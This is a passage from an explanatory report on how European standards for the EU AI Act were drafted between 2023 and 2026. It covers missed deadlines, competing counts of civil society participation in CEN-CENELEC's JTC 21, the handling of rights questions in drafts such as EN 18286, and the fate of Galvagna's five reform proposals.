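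Earlier reforms give only modest reason for optimism. The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation was meant to strengthen participation by consumers, workers and civil society, but Ho-Dac writes that they remained under-represented because they lacked resources and expertise. In December 2022 the EU reserved votes on harmonised standards for national standards bodies. Ho-Dac welcomes this as a first step because it reduces global industry's influence.

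International standards have also addressed rights only to a limited extent. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes this partly to a perceived lack of democratic legitimacy, which has confined rights and ethics to technical reports that contain no requirements. Ho-Dac lists three such reports, on ethical concerns, trustworthiness and bias. She also mentions ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility that includes respect for human rights but offers only guidance.

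A standard with real requirements would carry a different risk. If the Commission cited a standard on impact assessments, a company that completed the assessment properly could gain the presumption of conformity for the parts of the law the standard covered, even if its software later treated women unfairly.

### Facts that could settle part of the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about principle, such as how far a private organisation should be allowed to shape the law. The rest depends on facts, some of which will become clearer as JTC 21 finishes its standards.

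Ho-Dac's position depends on whether a committee can write a useful method for protecting rights without deciding how much harm is acceptable. Lawyers can check this by reading the finished standards clause by clause. If even the choice of what to measure favours some groups over others, the case for the ban ANEC and BEUC want gets stronger. But a ban would protect people better only if lawmakers wrote the missing rules themselves, and the negotiations on the AI Act are not a promising precedent.

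The test for the Commission is whether its officials would reject a standard that was technically sound but weak on rights. A rejection on those grounds would be good evidence that they would, but a lack of rejections would be harder to interpret, since officials may have had problems fixed during drafting.

It also matters whether rights experts change a standard's requirements or only its footnotes and annexes, and whether their employers influence what they propose. Outsiders can hardly find this out without minutes, drafts and a list of affiliations. This is a practical argument for Corporate Europe Observatory's demands, whatever the courts decide about the public's right to see the documents.

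## What happened in the drafting of the standards, 2023 to 2026

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to finish the AI Act's standards. By early December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one of them in the Official Journal, the quality management standard EN 18286.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission issued its first standardisation request in May 2023. A 2025 replacement moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to start. A timeline published by the Council of the EU projected delivery for the second half of 2026, so companies might have had to comply before the standards existed.

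Part of the delay probably came from a decision to write more of the text in Europe. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. The reason, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), was "the specificities of the European context". JTC 21's work plan, attached to the newsletter, describes building on international documents as a way to speed up delivery.

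In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, how they fitted together and what each one covered. That November its officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The draft of EN 18286 was the first standard from the Commission's request to go to public enquiry. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February, it had not cited any standard under the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it in October.

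ETUC's newsletter shows how far the main drafts had got in December 2025:

| Subject of the standard | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected to open on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected to open on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft due that month, enquiry planned by February 2026 |
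| Risk management | Drafters reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Cybersecurity | Drafters rewriting the text after a critical Commission review |
| Datasets | Working draft due around the new year, more contributors needed |
| Bias | Working draft due around the new year |

The drafts on datasets and bias, the most relevant to Davenport's shortlist example, were among the furthest behind. JTC 21 had already published several international standards as European ones, including guidance on risk management, but without a citation they give no presumption of conformity.

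In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards and other support were available. The amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026 set fixed dates instead, in December 2027 and August 2028. Companies can plan around these dates, but the rules could still start before the standards are ready.

### Who took part

JTC 21 created a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, at the initiative of Small Business Standards and ETUC. The Ada Lovelace Institute published Galvagna's paper two months later, so the paper cannot have prompted the group's creation. According to the European Commission, an ETUC representative has always chaired the group, and an ANEC representative recently became co-chair. Commission officials and a few people from industry attend its monthly meetings.

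The group defines inclusiveness as the committee both letting stakeholders attend and duly considering their input. It also planned indicators that JTC 21's working groups could use to check their own practice, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*. The group's most visible product is the newsletter, which grew from just over 100 subscribers in 2024 to about 500 by early 2026.

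About 200 people registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. Attendees included ANEC, ETUC, Small Business Standards, Equinet and the non-profits 5Rights and ForHumanity. People from SaferAI, also a non-profit, came as members of their national delegations, which is the form of participation closest to having a vote. The Commission also names Algorithm Audit, which studies bias in algorithms, as an active participant.

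According to the Commission, ECOS, the environmental coalition, seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. One of the four privileged places is therefore largely unused in AI standardisation, and students' groups and election monitors still have no such place.

EU grants to the four Annex III organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and the Commission says this funding covers most of their costs. But in its June 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation, it found that they still struggled with long processes, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills. Galvagna's interviewees had described much the same barriers three years earlier.

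Foundations funded some of the new capacity. With money from the European AI & Society Fund, ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, including Bulgaria, Cyprus and Greece. They met in Brussels in April 2025 for training and talks with the Commission's AI Office. In October ANEC ran a course on fundamental rights for civil society groups and prepared a checklist for them to use when commenting on drafts.

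The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency signed a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC in 2026 that lets it contribute research and legal expertise to JTC 21. This brings in human rights knowledge, for which Annex III has no category. But the agency is a public body and cannot speak for the groups Galvagna wanted to include. It also has no vote, and several of the main drafts were already well advanced when it signed.

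### Two counts of the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9%, about 13 people, from civil society. In January 2025, the European Commission replied that the full list had more than 200 experts but agreed that industry was in the majority.

On 14 March 2025 the task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

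The committee is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so the difference probably comes from the counting methods. Corporate Europe Observatory's count left out more than a quarter of the registered experts, and those it could identify may not be typical. The Commission gives no response rate for the questionnaire, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply. The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where outsiders cannot check them.

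How experts are grouped may matter even more. Suppose 55 of every 100 experts work for companies or consultancies, and ten of those 55 are self-employed consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory's method counts all 55 as business. If the ten consultants call themselves "independents" in the questionnaire, business drops to 45 and loses its majority. The Commission does not define "independents", and a self-employed consultant may well have AI companies as clients.

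The two figures are therefore compatible. The 9% is more informative for Galvagna's argument, because the questionnaire's majority includes regulators and professors as well as campaigners. The Commission also says JTC 21 has clearly more civil society experts than committees working on other product safety laws, but it gives no numbers.

### No traceable change to the text

There appears to be no public record of a civil society group changing a requirement in an AI Act standard, though there is evidence that groups tried. By September 2024 ANEC had submitted several documents on how AI standards relate to the stages of a product's life, and Equinet had submitted others on human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC and its experts contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning". It credits them with arguing for clear requirements but does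 not identify any that they obtained.

This is weak evidence that they failed, because JTC 21's drafts and its responses to comments are confidential. The Greek standards body did post CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry. Anyone with the finished standard can compare the two, but that would not show who asked for a change.

The October 2025 decision to let delayed standards skip the formal vote made late comments less useful. When a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, but companies could gain the presumption of conformity from the first version before anyone had acted on outsiders' objections. ANEC designed its checklist for the enquiry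 stage.

EN 18286 seems to have avoided this. Its catalogue entry in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the drafters probably had a chance to revise the text after the enquiry.

To finish the risk management standard sooner, the working group had already set aside earlier contributions on particular risks. It planned to return to them in 2026 in a separate catalogue of risks.

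### How the standards handle rights questions

The Commission's checklist for assessing standards includes an instruction to avoid interpreting the law, which gives committees little reason to settle rights questions. The checklist also calls for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively, and for requirements on the product's design and properties instead of the company's competence or resources.

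The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act's quality management duty. The standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For a company that sells hiring software, a lawsuit is an organisational risk, but the Act is meant to protect the applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. The rejection is good evidence that officials consider rights and will turn down an established standard that protects the wrong interests. It does not show whether they would reject one that named the right interests but protected them weakly.

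JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to cover the quality management duty, so the standard deals with a company's procedures. CEN-CENELEC says it translates the law into "practical processes which can be verified". A maker of hiring software that follows the standard can be presumed to have a compliant quality management system, but the presumption doesn't extend to the fairness of its shortlists.

The draft on bias comes closer to Davenport's example. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, it covers "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" (the deployer is the organisation using the system). On that description, the software maker and the employer would choose between equal numbers of men and women and equal selection rates, and the standard would help them measure how well they had met that goal. This is what Galvagna meant by a regulatory gap. But the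 newsletter describes an unfinished draft, which may also cover bias that companies are not free to accept.

Other drafts also concentrate on measurement. The dataset draft defines metrics for representativeness, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested might be a legal or moral question. The computer vision draft explains how to choose evaluation methods and interpret the results. In 2024 JTC 21 considered a separate document on defining accuracy thresholds, but moved the subject into its trustworthiness standard. The separate document's title suggests it would have explained how to choose a threshold rather than set one.

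In 2024 the working group on risk management also set up a subgroup on "risk acceptability", the issue Galvagna's argument began with. Her interviewees predicted that the committee would avoid such questions. The drafts so far mostly support that prediction, but the subgroup's answer will be the best test of it.

JTC 21 is also working on a document about assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights, as Ho-Dac suggested it might. ETUC's newsletter does not list it among the standards the Commission requested, so it may never give a presumption of conformity.

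### The fate of the five proposals

None of the sources on the drafting credits Galvagna's paper with any of the later changes.

It is unclear whether the Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace the standardisation regulation would change the list of Annex III categories. An Annex III organisation already represents the smaller firms that the proposal is meant to help.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that, instead of adopting common specifications, it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the late standards. It has since drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. That helps a software company work out whether the high-risk rules apply to its product, but not how much risk is acceptable.

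Several organisations now do some of the work Galvagna wanted a civil society hub to do. The task group publishes the newsletter, ANEC trains campaigners, and the French standards body AFNOR is using EU funding to prepare training materials for current and future JTC 21 members.

| Galvagna's proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add categories to Annex III | No new categories. The reported aims of the October 2026 proposal do not include any. |
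| Give more StandICT grants to civil society | StandICT funds individual experts, but civil society's share is unclear. The Commission has also offered separate grants to recruit experts from societal organisations, academia and small firms. |
| Create a civil society hub | No single hub. The task group, ANEC and AFNOR provide some of the information and training. |
| Use common specifications where standards fail to protect rights | The Act keeps the power in a narrower form. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use it. |
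| Set up a benchmarking institute | No institute. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. |
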